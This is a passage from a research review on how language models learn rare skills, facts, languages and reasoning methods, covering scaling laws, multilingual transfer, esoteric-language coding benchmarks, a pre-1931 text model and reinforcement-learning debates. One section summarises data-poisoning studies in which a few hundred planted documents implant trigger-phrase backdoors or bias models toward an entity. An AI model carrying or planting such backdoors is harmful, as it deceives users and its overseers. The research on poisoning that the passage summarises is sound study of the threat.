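Huang and colleagues then looked for the same effects in language models. They trained five models, with nominal sizes from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens, using OLMo's architecture and pretraining data. They inserted two tasks into this data, both very unlikely to appear in ordinary text.

For both tasks, the researchers chose 100 random tokens and gave each a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, "address analyze pony" means that "address" has a lower value than "analyze". A different third word marks the opposite answer. In the modular addition task, the third token's value is the sum of the first two tokens' values, minus 100 if the sum reaches 100. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs. The researchers trained on half of them and tested on the other half, so a model could do well on the test only by working out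 the hidden values.

The frequency of the inserted examples ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³ down to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ per token of training text. For the comparison task, a batch held about 4.2 million tokens, so the lowest frequency meant one example every ten batches. At that frequency, a full run of 50,000 batches included about 5,000 examples, enough for each training pair to appear once. The paper equates the highest frequency with about 1,000 examples per batch, but for the batch sizes it gives, 7.8 × 10⁻³ would mean at least 8,000.

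Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies and did better on pairs they had never seen. For modular addition, only the larger models with more frequent examples went beyond memorising pairs and learned the rule, an often sudden change known as grokking. To compare how models of different sizes represented each task, the researchers used a frequency of 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ for the comparison task and 7.8 × 10⁻³ for modular addition, which is more than 3,000 times as high. This difference roughly indicates how much more exposure a harder skill can require.

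The effect of model size depended on how frequent the comparison examples were. With 10 to 100 per batch, all the models followed roughly the same path, and the larger ones moved along it faster. With one per batch, the smaller models fell behind one after another, and each levelled off at a different loss. At this frequency, a larger model did better on the task than a smaller one that predicted ordinary text equally well. A later section on dangerous agents covers some experiments with filtered pretraining data that seem to conflict with this result.

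The spacing of examples mattered even when their frequency did not change. In one set of runs, the researchers inserted one comparison example in every batch, 10 every 10 batches, and so on up to 100 every 100, so every run had the same number and share of examples. Short gaps made almost no difference, but the models with the longest gaps did worse on the task.

In the last test, the researchers looked for interference directly in the neurons most involved in the comparison task. Training updates a model using the gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters alters the loss most. The researchers compared the gradient from ordinary text with the gradient for the comparison task, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means pointing the same way. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average similarity was 0.00008, with a spread of 0.02. In the 20-million-parameter model, it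 was 0.10, with a spread of 0.09, and it varied widely from batch to batch.

These figures show that ordinary text overlaps with the task more clearly than they show that it erases what the model has learned about the task. Taken at face value, a positive similarity means that ordinary text slightly helps the task, though the researchers attribute the values in the small model to chance collisions. They also did not test whether a small language model would learn the task if the interference were removed. The simple networks provide stronger evidence for the mechanism, while the language models mainly show that its predictions hold in a realistic setting.

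Huang and colleagues present their account as one part of the explanation, since larger models can also represent more functions and learn more from each example. Their experiments did not cover models above 4 billion parameters, models trained for unusually long relative to their size, or extreme frequencies. The researchers varied only frequency in the language models because they had no good measure of a natural task's complexity.

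### Skills in order of use

An earlier theory reaches a similar conclusion from simpler assumptions. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a model's abilities consist of separate units, or quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. A quantum might retrieve one fact or continue a numbered list. Models learn quanta in order of how often each one helps to predict the training text, and these frequencies follow a power law:

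frequency of the *k*th quantum ∝ 1 / *k*^(α + 1)

Either parameters or training data can limit how many quanta a model learns. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a model with ten times the parameters can hold ten times as many quanta. If a model needs some minimum number of examples to learn a quantum, more data brings rarer quanta above that minimum. Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083 in a family of open models. At that value, learning ten times as many quanta takes about twelve times as much data.

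The theory explains why a model's average loss can fall smoothly while particular abilities appear suddenly. Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial problem containing 500 subtasks of differing frequency. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly. They suggest that one could forecast a future ability by estimating how often it would help a model predict its training text.

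The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 of a very small model's predictions by the skill they seemed to rely on. Cluster size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08, and they put the method's uncertainty at 0.2 or more. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete units, since performance on most tokens improves gradually. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the effect of model size accurately but usually underestimates the effect of longer training.

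The theory also assumes that skills are independent and that parameters and data are separate limits. Huang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the two limits interact, because a larger model retains more from each example and so needs fewer. If skills build on one another, as both research teams would probably accept, a rare skill could also depend on a common one that the model must learn first.

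### Thresholds in mixed data

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found sharp thresholds of this kind for facts. They mixed invented biographies into web text and varied the biographies' share of the mixture. With 320,000 biographies, a 70-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing until their share rose above about 25%. A 410-million-parameter model, trained with four times as many biographies, recalled almost nothing at a 30% share and about 80% of the facts at 40%. Even at a 25% share, each of the 320,000 biographies made up less than a millionth of the text.

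Longer training barely helped below the threshold. At a share of 20%, Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, and its recall was still near zero. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks needed far fewer exposures because they trained on biographies alone, with no competing web text.

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by comparing the model to someone packing a knapsack. Storing a fact reduces the model's loss in proportion to how often the fact appears. Spending the same capacity on web text reduces the loss too, but by less and less as the model grows. A small model gains more from web text, so a fact below a certain frequency isn't worth storing. The threshold frequency falls as a power of the number of parameters:

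threshold frequency ∝ 1 / P^(α + 1)

For web text, the formula predicted an exponent of 1.28, and the measured exponent was 1.15. At the measured value, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. Gu and colleagues checked this on finished models, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for frequency. In the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models generally had lower thresholds, though the slope differed between families.

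The theory also predicts that deleting some of the biographies could increase the total number a model learns. If their overall share of the training data stays fixed, the model sees each remaining biography more often. Gu and colleagues confirmed this prediction with a model of 410 million parameters. Recall was near zero when they kept all the biographies or 62.5% of them, but about 40% when they kept 56%.

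Similar thresholds appeared when the inserted material taught a procedure for calculating the slope of the line between two points. Below a certain model size or share of examples, models failed to learn it. Because real text mixes easy and hard material, Gu and colleagues expect the jumps to be less distinct across a whole subject, even though each fact or procedure still has its own threshold.

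Gu and colleagues' marginal value and Huang and colleagues' utility both express the principle that a model's capacity goes wherever it reduces the average error most. A model can therefore fail to learn a skill that few texts require, even when it has ample room for it, because using that capacity on other text still reduces the average error more.

### Whether count or share matters

The competition that Gu and colleagues describe depends on a fact's share of the text, while Michaud and colleagues' minimum number of examples is an absolute count. If the corpus grows and the amount of rare material does not, the rare material's share falls but its count stays the same.

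In data poisoning, the number of examples seems to matter more than their share of the training data. A poisoning attack plants documents in the training data to change a model's behaviour. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) taught models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. It pretrained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, half of them on the usual amount of text for their size, about 20 tokens per parameter. Planting 100 documents failed, but 250 worked at every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, a share about 22 times smaller.

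This result may still be compatible with a threshold on share. If the corpus grows in proportion to the model, the number of examples needed is proportional to the threshold share multiplied by the number of parameters, P. With Gu and colleagues' measured exponent, that number changes as 1 / P^0.15. It would therefore be nearly constant, falling by only about a third between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The exponent comes from biographies, so applying it to a trigger phrase is only suggestive.

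But the calculation does not explain all the findings. Souly and colleagues trained the other half of their models, all of the two smaller sizes, on half or double the usual amount of text. The share of poisoned examples therefore varied fourfold while model size stayed the same, and the attack worked about equally well. In another experiment, they continued pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share. When they planted poisoned examples during post-training, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect.

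*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole et al., 2025) found the opposite with more ordinary material. The researchers inserted book passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times each into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. With the same number of copies, an 8-billion-parameter model memorised the inserted text less well in the larger corpus on nearly every measure. It also needed fewer copies to memorise the text than a 1-billion-parameter model did. In the smaller model, passages inserted only during the first quarter of training had left no measurable memory by the end.

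The most likely reason for the disagreement is that a trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the corpus, so ordinary text does little to change the model's response to it. A biography, however, resembles thousands of others, and training on those can disturb what the model has stored. Even for triggers, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German. If this explanation is right, count matters most for isolated associations, and share matters more for material that resembles the rest of the corpus.

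Most poisoning experiments also measure propensity rather than competence. Producing gibberish takes no skill, and a model that switches to German after a trigger must already be able to write some German. The planted documents teach the model *when* to do something it can already do. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour, such as carrying out a harmful plan in a particular situation, would need more documents.

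*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) also measures propensity. It describes planting comments in public discussions so that models would favour one named entity over another. When the planted comments made up a fixed share of the training tokens, the effect on base models was about the same at every size from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After instruction tuning, a form of post-training on example answers, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept under 15%. Even if a larger model retains rare material better during pretraining, that material won't necessarily have more influence on the finished assistant.

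Wei and colleagues' test questions come closer to measuring competence. On several tests, seeing a question even once made models more likely to answer it correctly, but they improved very little on unseen questions from the same tests and sometimes did worse. Huang and colleagues argue that memorising examples can be a first step towards learning a rule, but their models saw thousands of examples of one simple rule. A model that sees only a handful of documents by or about a rare agent could therefore learn to reproduce them without acquiring the agent's skills.

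The number of natural examples, unlike the number of poisoned ones, usually grows with the corpus. If developers collect ten times as much of the web, they will probably find about ten times as many pages by amateur locksmiths, so the share stays about the same. A larger model then has both more examples and a lower threshold. The exception is material that exists in a fixed amount, such as the surviving letters of one historical figure. Each expansion of the corpus dilutes it, so a small model trained for a very long time on new text could learn less of it than a model of the same size trained more briefly.

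## Rare and absent languages, human and programming

Common text competes with rare text for a model's capacity, but it can also teach skills that carry over to rare text. Researchers can use languages to measure both effects, because they can express the same story or algorithm in a language that is common in the corpus or in a rare one. If a model solves a problem in English or Python but fails at it in a rare language, it has learned a method but has trouble expressing it in the rare language.

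### How languages help and hinder one another

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, carried out 774 training runs on text from more than 400 languages, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They use the same kind of scaling law as Huang and colleagues, but replace the number of training tokens with an effective amount of data for one target language:

loss = L₀ + A / P^α + B / D_eff^β

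D_eff = S(D_t) + Σ τᵢ × S(Dᵢ) + τ_other × S(D_other)

P is again the number of parameters. D_t is the number of tokens in the target language, each Dᵢ is the number in one of a few other languages that have their own weights, and D_other covers everything else. Each τ converts tokens from other languages into an equivalent number of target-language tokens. If the target is Catalan and τ for Spanish is 0.1, ten Spanish tokens count as one Catalan token. The function S counts text in full on the first pass and at a falling rate on later passes, up to a fixed multiple of the original amount. Repeating a small collection of Swahili therefore helps for a while and then stops helping, but fresh text in other languages can still add to the total.

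With separate weights, the formula accounted for 82% of the variation in loss on language mixtures that the researchers held back from the fitting, compared with 66% when they grouped all the other languages together.

To find out which languages help which, they compared a model trained only on the target language with one trained half on the target and half on a second language:

transfer score = (2d − b) / d

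Here d is 42 billion tokens, the amount the first model trained on, and b is the total number of tokens the second model needs to reach the same loss. If the second language contributes nothing, the second model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, and the score is 0. If the second model needs only 63 billion, the score is 0.5. A negative score means the second language slows learning of the target language.

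Longpre and colleagues measured how much one language helps another for 80 pairs and estimated the rest of a table covering 38 languages. Closely related languages, such as Spanish and Catalan or Swedish and Norwegian, helped each other. English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of the 30 in the main comparison. But the average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't, so a typical partner did slightly more harm than good. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another did not predict how much the second helped the first.

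A second formula describes what happens as a model of fixed size takes on more languages, an effect that researchers call the *curse of multilinguality*. For K languages with equal amounts of text:

loss = L₀ + A × K^φ / P^α + B × K^ψ / D_t^β

The fitted exponents were φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04, so going from one language to 100 raises the size term by about 66% and lowers the data term by about 17%. Each language needs less text because some of what the model learns from the others carries over, but all the languages share the same parameters. To cover four times as many languages without doing worse at any of them, a developer needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the text, which is about 32% less text per language. This takes 3.8 times the compute, only about 4% less than training four separate models.

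The saving is that small because every language in this calculation has the same amount of text. In real corpora, some languages have far less text than others, and those languages have much more to gain from sharing. Another *ATLAS* experiment gives a better idea of how much. It trained models with 2 billion parameters on one language each, starting either from scratch or from a model that had already learned many languages. The models with the multilingual start stayed ahead until training had used 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Most of the world's languages have far less text than that. Even Hindi has less than 0.3% as much text as English in the collection *ATLAS* used.

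These results are all about average prediction error, which combines abilities that rarity probably affects differently. To answer a physics question in Swahili, a model has to understand the question, work out the answer and write it in good Swahili. It can learn the physics from English text, and it may understand the question from a few key words, but writing the answer requires Swahili vocabulary and grammar.

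### A language from one grammar book

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer et al., 2023) tests whether a model can translate Kalamang using a linguist's grammar, a word list and a small set of translated sentences supplied in the prompt. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a correct one.

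The best model scored 44.7 when translating into English and 45.8 when translating into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0, about 7 points higher in understanding Kalamang and about 11 points higher in writing it. In Google's 2024 tests, Gemini 1.5, which can take the whole book in its prompt, translated into Kalamang about as well as the human learner. A few hundred pages in the prompt made up for most of what the pretraining text lacked, at least for translating single sentences.

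The book contains explanations of the grammar and example sentences with English translations. One passage explains that Kalamang adds a suffix to the word for "village" to form the word for "villager", then gives a Kalamang sentence meaning "He gathered the village people." *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) separated the two and found that almost all the improvement in translation came from the example sentences. Training a small conventional translation model on those sentences worked about as well as giving a large model the book.

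The explanations are text *about* Kalamang and the examples are text *in* it, the same distinction drawn earlier for agents. Samples of a rare agent's behaviour may likewise help a model play it more than descriptions do. The comparison is limited, though, because translation depends heavily on vocabulary, which a model can learn from examples but not from a rule about suffixes. A description of an agent, by contrast, may mention goals and habits that the model already knows from elsewhere.

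### Programming languages that almost nobody uses

Programming languages allow a stricter test, because a program either produces the right output or doesn't. People invent esoteric languages as jokes or puzzles. These languages can express any computation that Python can, but hardly anyone writes in them.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on the same 80 problems in five such languages. Brainfuck has eight single-character commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. A Befunge-98 program is a grid, and execution can move through it in several directions. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda programs are built entirely from functions applied to other functions, and a Shakespeare program is the script of a play. The problems range from adding two numbers to classical algorithms taught in a first course, and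 a program had to pass six tests to count as correct.

The researchers couldn't inspect the models' pretraining data, so they estimated each language's rarity from the number of projects carrying its label on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. The best result for each language, across all models and prompting methods, was:

| Language | Labelled projects | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
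| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

Every prompt included full documentation for the language. Adding three solved examples raised the average score by only 0.8 percentage points, and giving a model eight attempts at each problem instead of one also made little difference. No model solved a problem above the easiest of the four levels.

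Examples helped much more in an earlier study, *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (Wang, Amjith and colleagues, 2025), where they raised accuracy in Pyth, a compressed relative of Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%. Sharma and Chopra attribute this to the models being able to reuse what they had learned about Python, which they could not do in languages whose programs are written as grids or stage plays. This fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that related human languages help each other most.

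Sharma and Chopra attribute the 89-point gap between Python and Befunge-98 to scarcity, but the table only partly supports this. Among the five esoteric languages, the models did best in Befunge-98, which has fewer labelled projects than Whitespace and far fewer than Brainfuck. They also solved a couple of problems in Shakespeare, the rarest of the five, and none in Whitespace. The languages' inventors deliberately made them awkward to use, and a person who had studied Brainfuck for years would still write it more slowly than Python. The comparison with Python therefore mixes the effects of rarity and difficulty.

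Sharma and Chopra also looked at how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of its programs were valid code, but many did the wrong thing. The faulty ones typically used the right kind of algorithm but moved one memory cell too far or turned the wrong way in the grid. In the other three languages, 70% to 100% of its programs had syntax errors that stopped them from running, and its Whitespace programs often contained visible characters. The EsoLang-Bench website, however, reports that most Befunge-98 and Shakespeare programs start running and then crash or loop forever, so the pattern probably depends on the model and the settings.

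These scores did not last long. According to the website, coding agents, which can run an interpreter and revise their work, did about twice as well as models working from prompts alone. The best of them reached 13.8% in Brainfuck. Then, in June 2026, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave six agents a full working environment, in which they could edit files, run any program and keep their work from one problem to the next. The study covered all the languages except Unlambda, whose interpreter was too slow. The average scores were:

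| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.3% |

In the first study, GPT-5.4 solved at most 11.2% of the problems in any of these languages, and none in Whitespace. It later solved nearly all the Whitespace problems with the same pretraining, so the first study can't have measured a limit on what the model had learned to do.

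The strongest agents mostly avoided writing Brainfuck and Befunge-98 by hand. They wrote Python programs that generated the code, and corrected these programs until the output worked. To print a capital A in Brainfuck, for example, a program has to set a memory cell to 65, which can mean typing the same character 65 times. A person or a model will easily lose count, so it is more reliable to generate the characters with a line of Python.

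Interpreter feedback alone was not enough to produce this result. In the first study, the models could already revise a program up to five times after seeing its errors, which is how GPT-5.4 reached 11.2%. The new environment also let the models work longer and use a familiar language as an intermediate step.

The six models differ far more on these problems than on mainstream coding tests. All six had presumably seen very little Whitespace, so differences in exposure are unlikely to explain why scores range from 11% to almost 100%. The stronger models were better at working around their lack of practice. Weak models thus seem to do much worse when a language is rare, while strong models are affected much less.

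### A model from before computers

The esoteric languages are rare, but the models had been trained on a great deal of text about programming. A more extreme test uses a model trained on no text about it. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin", with the same design and amount of computation, on web pages.

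The researchers gave pairs of old-text and modern models a standard set of short Python problems. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples. The researchers counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts was correct (pass@100). The old-text models did far worse than the modern ones and improved slowly as training computation grew.

All their correct programs were either a single line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples. The most interesting was a decoder for a rotation cipher, which replaces each letter with the one five places later in the alphabet. The prompt included the encoding function, and *talkie* copied it and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

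Levine and colleagues suggest that this success reflects an understanding of inverse functions. That is plausible, since a library from 1930 contains plenty of arithmetic and some cryptography. But a model that makes small random changes to its examples will sometimes make the right one when it has 100 attempts per problem, and one success isn't enough to rule out chance. Either way, *talkie* could use a familiar idea in an unfamiliar notation only when an example supplied almost all the notation.

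*Talkie* and its twin differ in more than their exposure to code. On general tests, *talkie* scored lower on average, though it did similarly well at basic language understanding and arithmetic. Removing questions that no one in 1930 could have answered roughly halved the gap. The researchers suspect that text quality accounts for some of the rest, because they had to rely on machine transcriptions of printed pages, which are often badly garbled. In controlled tests, a model trained on raw machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on transcriptions made by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised that to 70%. According to the talkie-lm project page, the two corpora also differ a good deal in subject matter.

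Some later text also leaked into the corpus, through wrongly dated documents and modern introductions to old books. An earlier, smaller version of the model reproduced facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and legislation, and the 13-billion-parameter model reproduces some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. A little writing about computers could have leaked in the same way, so the experiment tests extreme scarcity more than complete absence, though the model programs too poorly to have learned much from any such text.

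*Talkie* handles later English much better than code. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measured how many bits per byte models use to encode text from before and after their cutoff dates, where fewer bits mean better prediction. *Talkie*'s base model used 1.14 bits per byte before its cutoff and 1.61 after it, an increase of 41%. For Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model trained on the web, the increase past its own much later cutoff was 42%. New events and vocabulary made the later text harder to predict, by about the same proportion for both models.

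### Adding the missing code later

In May 2026, a developer known as ricdomolm reported in *talkie-1930-coder* on training *talkie* with 100,000 step-by-step records of AI agents working on software tasks. The test was 446 real problems from Python projects, which a model had to fix by exploring and editing the code. This is much harder than writing a short function.

Over five runs, the fine-tuned *talkie* solved between 16 and 23 of the problems, an average of 4.5%. The same training applied to the modern twin produced *talkie-web-coder*, which solved between 23 and 31 over three runs, an average of 5.75%. The twin's worst runs equalled *talkie*'s best, so pretraining on the web probably gives a small advantage. But *talkie*, which started with practically no knowledge of computers, still reached more than three-quarters of the twin's average score.

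Both scores are very low, and the gap might be larger between models good enough to solve half the problems. The twin is also a weak comparison, because general web pages contain much less code than the data developers use for serious coding models. Still, the result shows that a lack of programming in the pretraining text did not permanently prevent a model from learning to program. The model learned from later training what it could not learn from the prompt, but the training examples came from capable modern agents, so they taught the skill itself as well as the notation.

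It is not yet clear how much of this a larger model could do from examples in the prompt alone. Levine and colleagues planned to follow *talkie* with a model at about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. They estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model comparable to the original ChatGPT. If a larger model still wrote one-line programs, that would be stronger evidence that a prompt can't make up for a missing skill.

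### Unfamiliar manner, familiar skill

*Talkie* also allows a test of the reverse case, in which modern models imitate a manner that is natural to *Talkie*. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models can answer and write as people of an earlier period would have. Its two methods give very different results.

One test compares the probabilities that a model assigns to an authentic answer and to wrong ones. *Talkie*'s base model does best in every category. Models trained mainly on recent text can do worse than random guessing on the longer answers, because they assign a higher probability to a wrong answer in a modern style than to a right one in an old style.

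In the other, the models write their own answers. These are some of the scores, out of 100 except for the error in years:

| Model | Knowledge | Error in years | Human authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Talkie*, post-trained | 22.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.5 | 105.2 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50.2 | 84.2 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98.2 | 14.9 | 27.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.4 | 6.6 | 24.0 |

The strongest modern models have far more knowledge of the period than *talkie*, and their writing is almost as authentic. Kimi K3's writing even matches the intended period more closely than *talkie*'s. The two older, smaller Qwen models miss the intended period by about a century, which suggests that they write modern prose whatever the period. Fine-tuning the smaller Qwen model on period text considerably improved its results on the first method.

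The first method mostly measures propensity, since it depends on which style a model tends to produce, while the second comes closer to measuring competence. Researchers who used only the first could conclude that modern models can't represent the past, when the best of them just don't write that way by default. They could make the same mistake about any rare agent whose style a model assigns low probability.

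Victorian prose is a small share of a modern corpus, but there is still a lot of it, so it should be fairly easy to imitate for an unfamiliar style. Even so, no model scored above 33 for authenticity. Modern models can approximate an old style but don't master it, and they know the period much better than they imitate its writers.

If an agent's skills are common and only its manner is rare, a strong model should be able to play that agent nearly as competently as any other. It can work out what to do in a familiar form and convert the result, as GPT-5.4 did with Python and Brainfuck. Weaker models are likely to lose much more competence in the conversion.

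How much a poor imitation matters depends on the agent's goal. A burglar with an unconvincing accent can still open a lock, but one wrong greeting may expose a con artist posing as a member of a small religious community. The greeting would also be harder for the model to correct than a faulty program. The model can run a program, see an error within seconds and try again, but the people who could point out a mistake in a rare dialect or custom may be the ones it has to convince.

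## Rare ways of reasoning and how much exposure later training needs

GPT-5.4 could write Brainfuck by way of Python because it already knew the algorithms and lacked only practice with the notation. This workaround isn't available when the method of reasoning is itself rare. A model playing a careful investigator has to check each inference and drop theories that fail, whatever language it uses. If the pretraining text seldom shows these habits, the model has to learn them in later training.

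### Common numbers and common tasks

Early large models multiplied rare numbers less accurately than common ones, although the method is the same for both and a model that had learned it should do about equally well. Razeghi and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often individual numbers occurred in a pretraining corpus, then tested models on sums and products after showing them a few solved examples. Average accuracy closely followed the frequency of the first number in the problem, and the gap between common and rare numbers was very large in multiplication. Frequency may not explain the whole gap, because common numbers are often round and therefore easier to multiply.

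In a harder version, the models had to infer the operation from the solved examples. Accuracy was lower and still varied with frequency. Razeghi and colleagues suspected that the models were matching patterns from their pretraining text instead of working out the rule.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) offered a general reason to expect such results. Next-word prediction rewards models for favouring probable text, and the paper predicted that this bias would persist in tasks with exactly one right answer, where probability should be irrelevant. It predicted that models would make more mistakes when the right answer was an improbable string of words and, to a lesser degree, when the question was improbable. Models also did better on common variants of a task, such as forming acronyms from the first letters of words, than on equally hard rare ones, such as using the second letters.

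In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated the tests on o1, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It did much better than earlier models, and some of its largest gains came on rare variants such as second-letter acronyms. However, o1 was still more accurate on probable tasks and examples, and it used fewer thinking tokens on them. A reasoning model can therefore make up for some unfamiliarity by working longer, so unfamiliarity limits an agent less when it has plenty of time. Models have improved a lot since o1, so the gap in accuracy is probably smaller now.

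Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that reasoning draws on many documents that demonstrate a procedure. If so, every worked example of a method can help a model apply it to rare numbers, whatever numbers the example uses. The two findings are compatible, because a model that has learned a procedure only weakly may fall back on remembered answers. On this view, the method's frequency matters more for a capable model than the frequency of particular numbers.

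### Habits that reinforcement learning strengthens

Some methods of reasoning are probably rare even in text full of solved problems, because textbooks print the finished solution and usually leave out the author's failed attempts. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) counted how often models verified a result, backtracked from a failing approach, set subgoals, and worked backwards from the goal.

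"Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners" compared two models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Under the same reinforcement learning, Qwen improved far more than Llama. Qwen already showed habits such as checking its work and backtracking from failed attempts before this training, while Llama seldom did. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model produces, so in Llama there were few instances of these habits to strengthen.

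The researchers then primed the models by giving them a small amount of training on example solutions before reinforcement learning. After priming with examples that included backtracking, both models improved substantially. Examples with empty reasoning did not help, so the benefit did not come from longer answers alone. These examples even did harm, because Qwen stopped using the habits it had started with.

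Priming also worked when the examples showed the habits but reached wrong answers. Such examples can't have taught Llama much about solving Countdown, so it could apparently already check its work but rarely did, a lack of propensity that looked like a lack of competence. Continued pretraining on mathematical text filtered for the four habits also closed the gap with Qwen. The evidence comes from two small models and one simple game, but it shows that little text may be needed when a model merely underuses a way of reasoning.

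### What repeated attempts can show

A model's usual behaviour can hide abilities, so researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model has probability p of solving a particular problem on each independent attempt, then for that problem:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, one attempt will almost certainly fail, but 128 attempts include at least one success 72% of the time.

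In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to compare base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. They tested several model families, sizes and training algorithms. The trained versions solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models caught up and sometimes overtook them when given many. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models already contained every reasoning path the trained versions used, and that training had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

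A hypothetical case shows how both results can hold. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a set on any attempt, while the trained version always solves half of the problems and never solves the others. With one attempt per problem, the trained version solves 50% of the set and the base model solves 1%. With 128 attempts per problem, the trained version still solves 50%, but the base model solves 72%.

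One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Tsinghua paper: does RL really incentivize reasoning capacity* disputes an objection about long tasks. In the objection's example, a base model gets each of a task's 20 steps right half the time, so it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts, too rarely for sampling to reveal the ability in practice. If reinforcement learning raised the success rate of each step to 99%, the model would complete the task 82% of the time. The participant replies that if training only makes the available steps reliable, improvement must stop once they all are, even if that ceiling is very high.

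A model playing a skilled engineer or saboteur has to carry out many steps in a row, so greater reliability at each step can make an incompetent imitation competent, even if the model learns no new steps. But reliability won't help if the model never takes one of the necessary steps.

Other evidence suggests that later training can add abilities. Anthropic's account of the persona selection model cites a 2025 finding by Donoway and colleagues that small pretrained models appear to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch when fine-tuned on them. It contrasts this with work by Guo and colleagues from the same year, in which language models struggled to learn new encryption schemes uncommon in pretraining data. The chess result counts against the broad view that post-training only brings out abilities learned in pretraining, but it doesn't directly contradict Yue and colleagues'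 claim about reinforcement learning, because it involved fine-tuning.

### The edge of competence

Much of this dispute persists because nobody outside the companies that train the models knows exactly what the pretraining text contained. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating all the text themselves. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems and worked solutions. A program set the number of operations in each problem and could present the same calculation as a story about zoo animals, schools or a film festival. They counted a solution as correct only if every required step and the final answer were right.

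In the first experiment, the pretraining problems had 2 to 10 operations. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model could solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations, but almost none with 15 to 20. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on about 200,000 problems, using a different range of difficulty in each run.

Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42% on those problems and on harder ones with 15 to 20. Training on easier or much harder problems helped little. On problems within the pretraining range, training raised pass@1 but never pass@128, regardless of how difficult the training problems were.

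Zhang and colleagues use this pattern to reconcile the two sides. Yue and colleagues tested mainly mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers well, so the base models could already solve most of the problems that further training could have taught them to solve. Studies that reported new abilities generally used invented tasks with little pretraining coverage. In Zhang and colleagues' account, reinforcement learning adds ability when pretraining has left room for improvement and the training problems are at the model's *edge of competence*, meaning that the model usually fails them but occasionally succeeds.

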